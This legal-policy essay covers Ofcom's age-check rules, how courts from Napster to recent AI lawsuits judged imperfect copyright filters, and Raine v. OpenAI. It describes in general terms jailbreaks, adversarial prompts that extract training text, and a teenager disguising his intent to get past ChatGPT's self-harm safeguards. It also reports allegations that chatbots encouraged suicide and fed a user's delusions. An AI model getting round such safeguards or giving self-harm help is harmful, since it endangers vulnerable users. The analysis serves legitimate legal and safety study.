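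### Ofcom's "highly effective" age checks

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites that publish pornography to check ages, so that children are "not normally able" to encounter it. The word "normally" allows some failure, as Congress's standard for medicine bottles does. The check must also be "highly effective" at correctly determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom, the communications regulator, lists four criteria for "highly effective" checks in its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025).

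An age check must be technically accurate, which means it gets ages right in laboratory tests. It must be robust enough to work despite bad lighting, cheap cameras and children trying to fool it. It must be reliable, which means it uses trustworthy evidence and doesn't class the same user as a child one day and an adult the next. It must also be fair, which means, for example, that its error rates aren't much higher for some ethnic groups.

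Ofcom names seven methods that can meet the criteria, including matching a face to a photo ID, checking a credit card and using software to estimate age from a face. Asking users to tick a box saying they are 18 does not qualify. Even a listed method has to work well in practice. For example, if the age-estimation software could easily misjudge a 17-year-old's age by seven years, Ofcom suggests that the site require a second check for anyone who appears to be under 25.

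Ofcom considered numerical thresholds for age checks, such as 99% accuracy, but decided against them "at this stage", according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online*. AVPA, the trade association for age-check companies, had wanted to require checks to stop more than 95% of under-18s and more than 99% of under-16s. It argued that without numbers, a website can't know how strict to be (Biometric Update's *Highly effective age assurance poorly defined in Ofcom consult says AVPA*). Ofcom's Daniel Fitter has since said that thresholds "may play a role" over time (Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness*).

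The complaint from AVPA's members is sound, although they would benefit from a standard they could certify. Judge Tjoflat made much the same objection in the LabMD case, that nobody could tell from the order what the company had to do. But a laboratory accuracy rate would not fully solve the problem, because software could correctly judge 99% of users who showed their own faces and still let in every child who held up a photograph of an adult.

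Ofcom deals with that kind of trick separately. It accepts that some children will get past the checks, but requires providers to take appropriate steps against methods that children can easily access and might reasonably be expected to use. A site would probably fail if its face scan accepted a still photograph, or if it couldn't tell whether a credit card belonged to the person using it. A site also breaks the rules if it encourages children to avoid the check with a VPN, which can make them appear to be in another country. Photo ID checks should detect fakes that a child could make or obtain, so a site may not be at fault if a professional forgery gets through.

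This approach has an advantage over a fixed pass rate because the provider's duty grows as a workaround spreads. A method that only a few children know may not be "easily accessible", but it becomes so once it is popular on social media. The provider then has to respond, even if Ofcom hasn't changed its guidance. The same rule would suit jailbreaks fairly well, because a developer would have to deal quickly with any that were circulating publicly. But a regulator concerned about weapons would need to assume a more capable adversary than an ordinary child.

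Ofcom's limits on over-blocking are weaker than the American and Chinese ones. It says checks should be easy to use and work for everyone, because otherwise they could "unduly prevent adult users from accessing legal content", but these are principles for providers to consider, with no figure like 90% or 5%. The planned British ban on social media for under-16s shows how checks could exclude people who are old enough to use a service. Ofcom has applied the same four criteria to the ban and accepted only four methods, all of which use photo ID directly or as a fallback. About 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving license, according to VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026).

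Early results are mixed. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025. It found that circumvention "appears low", though children may not admit to it. Some services had skipped steps in the guidance, such as checking that the face on camera belongs to a live person. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age checks. A child turned away by one site can go to another, just as an attacker can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. A pass rate for each site would not prevent this. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) therefore argues for further layers of protection in app stores, operating systems and devices.

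A standard with no numerical threshold is easiest to enforce against companies that have done nothing. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks (Ofcom, 2026). It is harder to judge a check that exists but lets some children through. Ofcom may have to do so in its investigation of Pornhub's age checks, announced later that month (Ofcom, 2026).

The guidance also covers AI tools that can generate pornographic images, audio or video. A company whose tool is not meant for this can avoid the age-check duties by adding safeguards. Ofcom suggests blocking certain keywords, filtering outputs, removing pornography from the training data and having testers attack the tool. The safeguards must "secure the outcome" of preventing pornography, and a ban in the terms of service is not enough. Read literally, this test is far stricter than the one for age checks,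 since a single successful jailbreak would mean the company had failed it. But a company that fails can keep the tool if it adds an age check, which only needs to keep children out "normally", so Ofcom can reasonably be strict about the first safeguard.

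## Copyright filters from Napster to chatbots: how courts have judged imperfect filtering

Regulators accept medicine bottles that some children can open, but in 2001 an American judge kept Napster, a free service for swapping songs, offline until it could block every song the record companies had listed. Its filter was missing about one file in 170. Courts have since rarely demanded as much of other companies' efforts to stop copyright infringement, including the filters on chatbots.

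### Napster and the renamed songs

Napster ran a central index showing which users had which songs, while the songs themselves stayed on the users' computers. The record companies sued Napster over its users' copying, relying on two kinds of liability for someone else's infringement. Contributory infringement, as courts then understood it, covered a company that knew about infringement and materially helped it. Vicarious infringement covers a company that profits from infringement while declining to use its power to stop it. The courts found that Napster was probably liable for both.

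The first injunction against Napster banned it from helping anyone copy the record companies' music. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (Beezer, 2001), the Ninth Circuit thought this put too much of the burden on Napster. *The death spiral of Napster begins* recounts that on March 5, 2001, Judge Marilyn Patel issued a narrower order, which gave Napster 72 hours to remove any song the companies named. For each song, the companies had to supply the artist, the title and at least one file name from Napster's index.

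Napster's filter compared file names with a list, so users evaded it by changing the names. Napster (2001) told the court in an April compliance report that people were adding numbers and foreign characters, and that another company had supplied a program that converted file names into Pig Latin. Napster hired 15 more people to find variations, paid $750,000 for six months' use of a database of misspellings, and began closing the accounts of users who disguised their files. By then it had blocked about 1.7 million file names, and the average user was sharing fewer than half as many songs as before.

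The new filter also blocked too much. To catch Jimi Hendrix's "Purple Haze", it might exclude any file whose name contained both "Jimi" and "Purple", even if the file was something else.

Napster then switched to audio fingerprinting, which identifies a song by its sound, so renaming a file doesn't evade it. It suspended file transfers to install the system and asked Patel in July for permission to resume them. Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* reports that Patel rejected a blocking rate of 99.4%. Napster's lawyer said his engineers had told him they would never reach zero errors. The record companies' lawyer replied that even one unauthorized song could reach millions of people.

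Napster's lawyer also gave the error rate as 0.02%, because the music industry's monitors had found only 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files. That figure and the 0.6% miss rate, which is 30 times higher, probably measure different things. The 0.02% is the share of all files on the service that should not have been there, which can be tiny even with a poor filter if most files are lawful. To judge the filter, a court needs to know what share of the forbidden files it missed.

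### "Everything feasible"

Napster appealed, arguing that Patel had imposed a new standard of "zero tolerance". She had told the company, "The standard is, to get it down to zero." Beezer (2002), in *A&M Records v. Napster*, affirmed her order and explained that it applied only to songs the record companies had properly listed. For those songs, Napster had to "do everything feasible" to block the files.

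That standard does not require perfection, but it is stricter than reasonable care. A precaution can be feasible even if it costs more than the harm it prevents or blocks a lot of lawful music, and the Ninth Circuit weighed neither the expense nor the blocked music. Patel had found that Napster could still improve the new filter, and the judges held that this was enough to justify keeping the service shut down. Napster never resumed its file transfers and went bankrupt in June 2002.

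However, neither court was deciding whether a company that had filtered carefully from the beginning would have been liable. The courts had already found Napster probably liable, and Patel was enforcing an order to stop. The Ninth Circuit also reviewed the terms of the order only for abuse of discretion, so it could affirm them without agreeing that they were the best ones.

Napster also argued that its duty to police the service was too vague, much as LabMD later argued about its duty to have a reasonable security program. Napster's argument failed because Patel had specifically told it to search its index for the listed songs and block them.

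### Grokster and the missing filter

The next file-sharing programs had no central index that a court could order their makers to filter. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let users find files on each other's computers, and made money from advertising. In court, both companies relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling on Sony's video recorder, which protected companies that sell a product with substantial lawful uses, even if they know some customers will infringe.

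In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. Both companies had courted Napster's former users, and both earned more when people used the software more. Neither had tried to develop a filter, which the Court treated as further evidence that they wanted the infringement.

Under a limiting footnote in the opinion, a company isn't liable merely for failing to take steps against infringement if there is no other evidence of intent. The absence of a filter could therefore support a case against Grokster but wasn't enough on its own. The Court had no reason to say how good a filter would have needed to be, and even an imperfect one might have helped the companies if they had made a serious effort to make it work.

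### What Cox left of the Napster standard

Cox Communications, an internet provider, took a few steps against infringement. In 2013 and 2014 the record industry sent it 163,148 notices about subscribers who were sharing music, and Cox cut off 32 subscribers in response (Rzonca, Jacobs and Simler, 2026, *In Vacating $1 Billion Judgment, the Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

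On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the contributory claim. It held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A provider is not liable merely because it kept serving a customer it knew was infringing.

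All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected that under the majority's rule, providers can escape liability without making any effort to police their subscribers (Haug Partners, *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*).

Record companies can no longer base a contributory claim, as *Napster* allowed, on a service's knowledge of particular infringing files and its failure to remove them. They would have to show that the service encouraged the copying or had little other use. They might have been able to prove that against Napster, but could hardly do so against a general chatbot.

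But the duty to police the service came mainly from vicarious liability, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case against Cox. An AI developer has far more power than an internet provider to stop infringement, because it runs the model and can inspect every answer. However, the copyright owner must also show that the developer profits directly from infringement. The Fourth Circuit found that Cox did not, because its subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Many chatbot subscribers also pay a flat monthly fee.

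A judge enforcing an order against a company that is probably liable can therefore still require "everything feasible," but fewer companies will now reach that stage.

### Filters as evidence of fair use

Authors and publishers who sue AI companies usually object first to the use of their works to train models. The companies reply that training is fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. A model that gave every user a free copy of a novel would compete with the novel, so a filter that prevents this helps support the fair use defense.

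Filtering helped Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025). Judge William Alsup assumed that Claude's underlying models had memorized the authors' books and could have reproduced them. But Anthropic had put software between the models and users to block infringing text, and the authors did not allege that any had reached users. Alsup held that the training was fair use and remarked that the authors would have "a different case" if users had received infringing text. Without that allegation, he didn't have to decide how much infringing output would have changed the result.

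Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had trained its Llama models not to repeat their training text. Its expert used adversarial prompts, designed to extract that text, and got no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria concluded from this evidence that Llama could not produce enough of the books' text to matter. Meta won on fair use, largely because the plaintiffs had little evidence of harm to their sales.

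This was a stronger test than counting what ordinary users received, because if someone who is trying to extract a book gets only 50 words, a casual reader is unlikely to get a chapter. But the finding covered only those authors' books and those extraction methods. A better method or a more widely copied book might have produced more.

### Concord and the filter that became evidence

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers had examples of Claude reproducing their lyrics despite a filter, and Anthropic replied that it had always had guardrails against this and that any failure was a "bug", not a "feature", according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

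The two sides agreed on terms for the guardrails, and Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement in January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its existing filters and apply similar ones to new models. The publishers could report lyrics that got through, and Anthropic then had to investigate promptly. Unlike Patel's order, the agreement did not set a success rate that the filters had to meet.

In March 2025 Lee refused the publishers a preliminary injunction, partly because the agreement already dealt with the harm they attributed to Claude's answers, as Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains. The filter had failed before and might fail again, but the agreement required Anthropic to maintain it and investigate failures.

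Seven months later the same guardrails counted against Anthropic, when Lee let the publishers revive their claim that the company had contributed to its users' infringement. At that time, the publishers had to show that Anthropic knew about the infringement. Loeb & Loeb report that the guardrails analyzed prompts and answers, so they could have alerted Anthropic to lyrics in Claude's output. At this stage of the case Lee had to decide only whether the allegation was plausible, so Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* goes too far in describing the guardrails as proof that Anthropic knew.

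Even so, the reasoning discouraged developers from checking their outputs, because a company that never looked would have been harder to accuse of knowing what they contained. *Cox* has removed most of this problem, since knowledge alone no longer makes a company liable. The publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious claims in April 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

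The music publishers still accuse Anthropic of directly infringing the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's answers, as PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports. Direct infringement doesn't depend on fault, so a careful developer whose model reproduces a song could be as liable as a careless one. A good filter could still reduce the damages, because a serious effort to block lyrics is some evidence that the leaks weren't willful. American courts can award $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, so the total for 499 songs could range from about $374,000 to $75 million.

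Anthropic answers that the person who writes the prompt infringes, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in the case. At a December 2025 hearing that Law360 covered, Anthropic had already asked the court to make the publishers hand over their investigators' prompts. If Anthropic is right about who infringes, *Cox* would protect it from most claims over what users extract, however poor its filter.

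EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Lee heard arguments on October 21, 2026 and did not rule that day. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she suggested "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. At another hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*.

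### Twenty-four copies in 20 million chats

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products, and said those results had taken tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts. The newspaper replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

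In 2025 Judge Stein, who also dismissed the robots.txt claim, let the *Times* pursue a contributory infringement claim that OpenAI was liable for what other users extracted. The newspaper abandoned that claim after *Cox*, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In August 2026 Stein permanently dismissed the news publishers' contributory infringement claims and refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new ones against Microsoft, according to the same site's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

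The outputs still matter to fair use. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one per 833,000 chats. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag supports OpenAI's approach and argues that courts should judge a model by its outputs "under realistic conditions".

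This figure is a sensible starting point for assessing market harm, because if readers almost never use ChatGPT to obtain articles, the newspapers can't have lost many subscriptions to the copies it produces. But it has the same weakness as Napster's 0.02%. Most of the 20 million chats presumably had nothing to do with news, so the figure is poor evidence of how often someone who wanted an article could get one. Also, at the same rate, a billion chats would produce about 1,200 copies.

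The publishers' examples have the opposite weakness, since they show that copying was possible but not that ordinary readers did it. A court could learn more from a test that has people ask for articles in several plausible ways and records how many attempts they need. Stein had not ruled on fair use by early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

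### Munich and the simple prompt

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics reproduced by ChatGPT. The court upheld most of the claims brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, over lyrics by nine well-known authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

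The court held OpenAI responsible rather than its users. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models, and that the prompts were so simple that the models, not the users, determined what the answers contained. Under this reasoning, a court could reach a different result if a user supplies half the song or works for hours to extract the rest.

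Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court also held that the lyrics memorized inside the model were a reproduction. An output filter cannot fix this, because the copy exists even if no one sees it. Alsup had made a similar assumption about Claude's models but still ruled for Anthropic on the training, partly because the filter kept the text from users. OpenAI would probably need a filter and either a license or a retrained model to comply fully in Germany. Conventus Law's *Germany Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court* suggests combining such measures.

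The appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. In July 2026, GEMA won most of a second case against the AI music generator Suno, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that this judgment isn't final either.

The Guangzhou Internet Court in China had dealt more directly with a partial filter in February 2024. A company's image generator could draw the Japanese superhero Ultraman. After the rights holder sued, the company blocked his name, but the generator still drew him when users typed the name of a particular version of the character. The court ordered the company to extend its keyword filter until normal prompts related to Ultraman no longer produced infringing pictures. The order addressed the same weakness as Napster's first filter, but it required less because the company didn't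 have to block every workaround.

In England, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the pictures that Stability AI's image generator produced before the court reached judgment on it. It did so partly because Stability had blocked the prompts in question, which already gave Getty what it would have got from an injunction.

### How much the user's effort matters

The AI rulings so far are hardest on developers when an ordinary request produces the protected work. The Munich judges relied on the simplicity of the prompts, and the Guangzhou court's order referred to normal use. In *Kadrey*, Meta benefited from evidence that even adversarial prompts extracted very little. No court has yet ruled on a chatbot that withholds a work from ordinary users but gives all of it to someone who tries hard enough, although the *Times* and *Concord* cases both raise the issue.

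Napster was not excused because its users renamed files to get past its filter. Renaming was easy, users shared their methods, and the record companies had already told Napster which songs to block. The Concord agreement likewise gives Anthropic specific duties once a publisher reports a leak. In both cases, the company had to respond to a failure it knew about, even if nobody could have expected it to prevent the failure at first.

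A reported universal jailbreak gives a developer something specific to fix, as the record companies' list did for Napster. But a rule that required developers to do everything feasible, without weighing the drawbacks, would encourage filters like the one that blocked any file with "Jimi" and "Purple" in its name. A chatbot with a similar filter could refuse nearly every question about viruses.

Copyright filtering is also easier than filtering dangerous answers because known works can be listed. Napster could compare each file with known recordings, and an AI company can compare an answer with known lyrics. Nobody can list every dangerous answer in advance, so a developer blocking help with weapons has to judge what an answer would enable someone to do.

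The reasoning that favors developers in copyright cases when leaks are rare applies less well to safeguards against dangerous information. Lost sales add up gradually, so a publisher may hardly notice if one determined person extracts an article after 10,000 attempts. But if that person extracts working instructions for making a pathogen, the 9,999 earlier refusals may not have prevented any of the harm.

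## Raine v. OpenAI: when a user gets around a chatbot's protections

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which says he had worked around the chatbot's protections. Here, unlike with copyright filters, the user who allegedly got past the protections was the one harmed. American courts have dealt with misused products for decades, and their rules rarely excuse a maker just because the user did something forbidden.

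### What the family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Their lawyers later expanded the allegations in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which is mainly about OpenAI's deliberate decisions.

In 2022, OpenAI's guidelines instructed ChatGPT to decline requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. It instructed the model to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but also said the model "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra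 care, which still said the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

The family describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording they quote is narrower. The two sides may well disagree about how much protection OpenAI removed.

The Raines also allege that the remaining safeguards weakened as conversations went on. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a single-message test of requests for self-harm instructions. It scored 73.5% in results for longer conversations that OpenAI published in August 2025. The second test may also have used harder examples, so the drop may not be due to length alone. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the company was working on preventing this.

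OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. The software also scored the last image he sent as zero risk. A software error could explain the missed image, but not the company's failure to act on the messages that were flagged.

### OpenAI's answer

In its response, filed in November 2025 and quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed the harm at least in part to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company said that ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. It also denied that ChatGPT caused his death, noting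 that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and limit the company's liability, TechSpot reported. This contract argument is probably its weakest. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and its Supreme Court held in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) that a manufacturer cannot use contract terms to define its own responsibility for a defective product. Adam's parents are also suing for their own loss, and they didn't agree to his terms of use on their own behalf.

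The arguments about misuse and causation are more serious, and similar ones will come up in many other cases.

### Where the litigation stands

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI in California state court and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). *Raine* is one of them. Judge Ethan Schulman is now in charge of the shared pretrial work, but each family keeps its own claim. In August, he approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

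The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Schulman does not seem to have ruled on the misuse defense, and neither side seems to have announced a trial date or settlement in *Raine*.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and that some point out how easily users can get around certain guardrails. These suits are closer to the Tapplock padlock case than to *Raine*, because a state can win by proving that a promise was misleading, without proving that a safeguard's failure caused a death.

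Other suits concern people harmed by someone else who used ChatGPT. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, alleges that the chatbot intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself (Fortune (2025)). Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits over a February 2026 school shooting. They say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public (2026)).

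### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for an injury caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The rule doesn't cover services, so OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service.

The best-known ruling on this point is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go forward. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that Conway treated the app as a product because those claims concerned its design features. She distinguished those features from the ideas and expressions in the chats. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

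This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its design affects people mostly through the sentences it produces. An app with no age check has a design problem in the ordinary sense, and so does a system that flags 377 messages and does nothing further. A complaint about one cruel or dangerous reply is harder to classify, though the Raines can argue that the reply followed from instructions OpenAI wrote.

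*Garcia* also has limited weight in San Francisco. It is an early ruling by a trial judge in another state, and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), it is also unsettled whether Section 230 applies. This federal law protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, so it is hard to apply to text that the company's own model has written.

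If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines lose their strict liability claims but not their negligence claims. Futurism went too far in suggesting that services are exempt from negligence claims too. Doctors and accountants provide services, and people regularly sue them for negligence.

### Two ways to prove a bad design

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two ways for an injured person to show that a design is defective. The first is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The second is to show that the design caused the injury, after which the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. European data-breach law similarly puts the burden of proof on the company.

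Jurors can apply the first test only when they know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. The court set this limit in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car's wheel and floor behaved in a crash. Most jurors could probably say whether they would expect a chatbot to give a 16-year-old help with suicide. But they have no everyday basis for saying whether a filter should stop 97% or 99.5% of expert attacks on a model's chemical weapons safeguards. A claim over that sort of jailbreak would have to be tried under the second test, with experts on both sides.

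Many other states expect the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, calls a design defective when such an alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. California treats a safer alternative as one factor rather than a requirement, but plaintiffs there usually propose one.

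The Raines' alternative design is a flat refusal. OpenAI had used flat refusals for two years and, the Raines say, still refused requests for copyrighted text in much the same way, so it could hardly call the design impossible. It is less clear that the design is better. Someone who is refused song lyrics loses very little, but someone who confides suicidal thoughts and gets "I can't answer that" may feel rejected at the worst moment. OpenAI's instruction to keep talking therefore had a sensible purpose.

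A less blunt alternative would let the model continue the conversation and refer the user to human help, but refuse any information about suicide methods however the user asked, and bring in a person after repeated warning signs. OpenAI would find it harder to argue against that design because it keeps most of what the company wanted from the 2024 change. The Raines need to show only that the design would have been reasonably safer and probably would have made a difference to Adam, not that it would have worked every time.

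### The cost-benefit formula

Judge Learned Hand expressed the reasonable care standard as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor when the man who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss, omitting the precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it is more useful to compare B with L times the reduction in P.

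Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter costs a developer $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million a year. That $5 million reduction is more than the filter costs, so leaving it out is careless, even though the harm probably wouldn't have happened in any given year and the filter leaves half of the risk in place.

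The burden includes over-blocking. If the filter also blocks harmless requests worth $2.5 million a year to the people who made them, the total burden is $5.5 million, and a careful developer could leave it out. The law also wouldn't require a second filter that cost another $3 million and cut the risk only from 1% to 0.8%, because it would reduce expected harm by just $1 million. Reasonable care therefore doesn't require every possible safeguard, and a developer that had adopted all the safeguards worth their cost would not be negligent if the next jailbreak succeeded.

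The formula is much less helpful for catastrophes. Cutting the chance of a $50 billion harm by one in 10,000 also saves $5 million a year in expectation, but nobody can measure such a small probability reliably, and two honest experts' estimates could differ by a factor of 100. L also includes losses that the developer could not afford to pay, which a company considering only its own budget might ignore.

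Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instructions, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula is still a good guide to the evidence. In *Raine*, OpenAI would have needed no new detection technology to act on warnings its software was already producing, though paying people to review them would have cost money. The larger burden would have fallen on users who wanted to talk about dark feelings privately and safely.

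Some plaintiffs have argued negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. In four of the early coordinated cases, they rely on the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Deliberate encouragement will be hard for them to prove, because a developer can carelessly release a model that encourages suicide without intending it to.

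### Tugboats without radios

A developer might answer that its safeguards were as good as everybody else's. Hand addressed that defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the barge case. Two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, lost their coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast in March 1928. A radio broadcast had forecast the bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Adequate sets were available cheaply, but only one towing line had supplied them to its tugs.

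Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He wrote that an industry's usual practice is often a fair measure of prudence but can't be the final one, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device. Some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

OpenAI could argue that its testing of GPT-4o was normal for 2024, when safety benchmarks commonly stopped after a single message. Cisco has since criticized such benchmarks for understating the risk. The Raines would reply that OpenAI knew people had long conversations with ChatGPT and could have tested them. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the jury could agree with the Raines even if every competitor had tested in the same way.

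Industry custom still counts as evidence, and it can hurt a developer more than it helps. If most large companies run an output filter for biological weapons and one does not, that company has to explain why it could not take the same precaution as its rivals. Hand's rule does risk hindsight bias, because almost any untried precaution can look obvious after a death. The radio receivers in 1928 were already on sale and reasonably reliable. A safeguard that existed only in a research paper would be a much weaker basis for liability.

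### Misuse that a developer should expect

OpenAI's main defense works only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Under California's standard jury instruction, OpenAI must prove that the misuse was so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable to the company, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Manufacturers have to design for foreseeable misuse, such as standing on a chair or driving too fast.

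By this standard, it is not extraordinary for a distressed teenager to rephrase a question after a refusal. OpenAI's rules suggest that it expected such behavior. Its *Education terms*, which apply to students rather than ordinary customers, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The February 2025 Model Spec required the model to treat disallowed content in disguised form the same as the plain version.

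OpenAI can fairly answer that it could not foresee this particular bypass, and that if every ban in a contract proved the banned conduct was foreseeable, companies would have a reason to stop writing such bans. Its stronger argument may be that it did foresee disguised requests and took reasonable steps against them, including the 100 or so referrals to sources of help. That argument depends on whether the safeguards were adequate, and Adam's breach of the terms adds little to it.

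OpenAI could cite the number of referrals as evidence that ChatGPT kept doing what a careful designer would want, while the plaintiffs could cite it as evidence that the company's systems recognized a crisis 100 times and only ever responded with a suggestion Adam Raine was ignoring.

### Sharing the blame

A jury may reduce a user's damages for misuse even if the misuse was foreseeable. California follows pure comparative fault, which reduces an injured person's recovery in proportion to their share of the blame, and its courts apply this rule to strict product liability as well as negligence. If a jury put a user's losses at $10 million and the user's share of the blame at 30%, the developer would pay $7 million. A jury would judge a 16-year-old against a reasonably careful person of the same age and experience.

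The calculation is different when a jailbreaker hurts a stranger, because the stranger is not at fault. In California, each defendant may have to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of losses such as pain. Suppose a victim has $4 million in medical bills and $6 million in pain and suffering, and the jury puts 20% of the fault on the developer and 80% on the attacker. If the developer was negligent and the attacker has no money, the developer would owe the full $4 million plus 20% of the $6 million, or $5.2 million in total. The victim would go without the other $4.8 million.

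### When another person's act breaks the chain

Courts sometimes treat a later act as the only legal cause of a harm because it is so independent of the original mistake, and for a long time they treated suicide that way. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a merely negligent defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person could still understand and control what they were doing, but can be liable if the negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse. Courts have been more willing to find liability when the defendant had a special duty to look after the person, as a hospital does.

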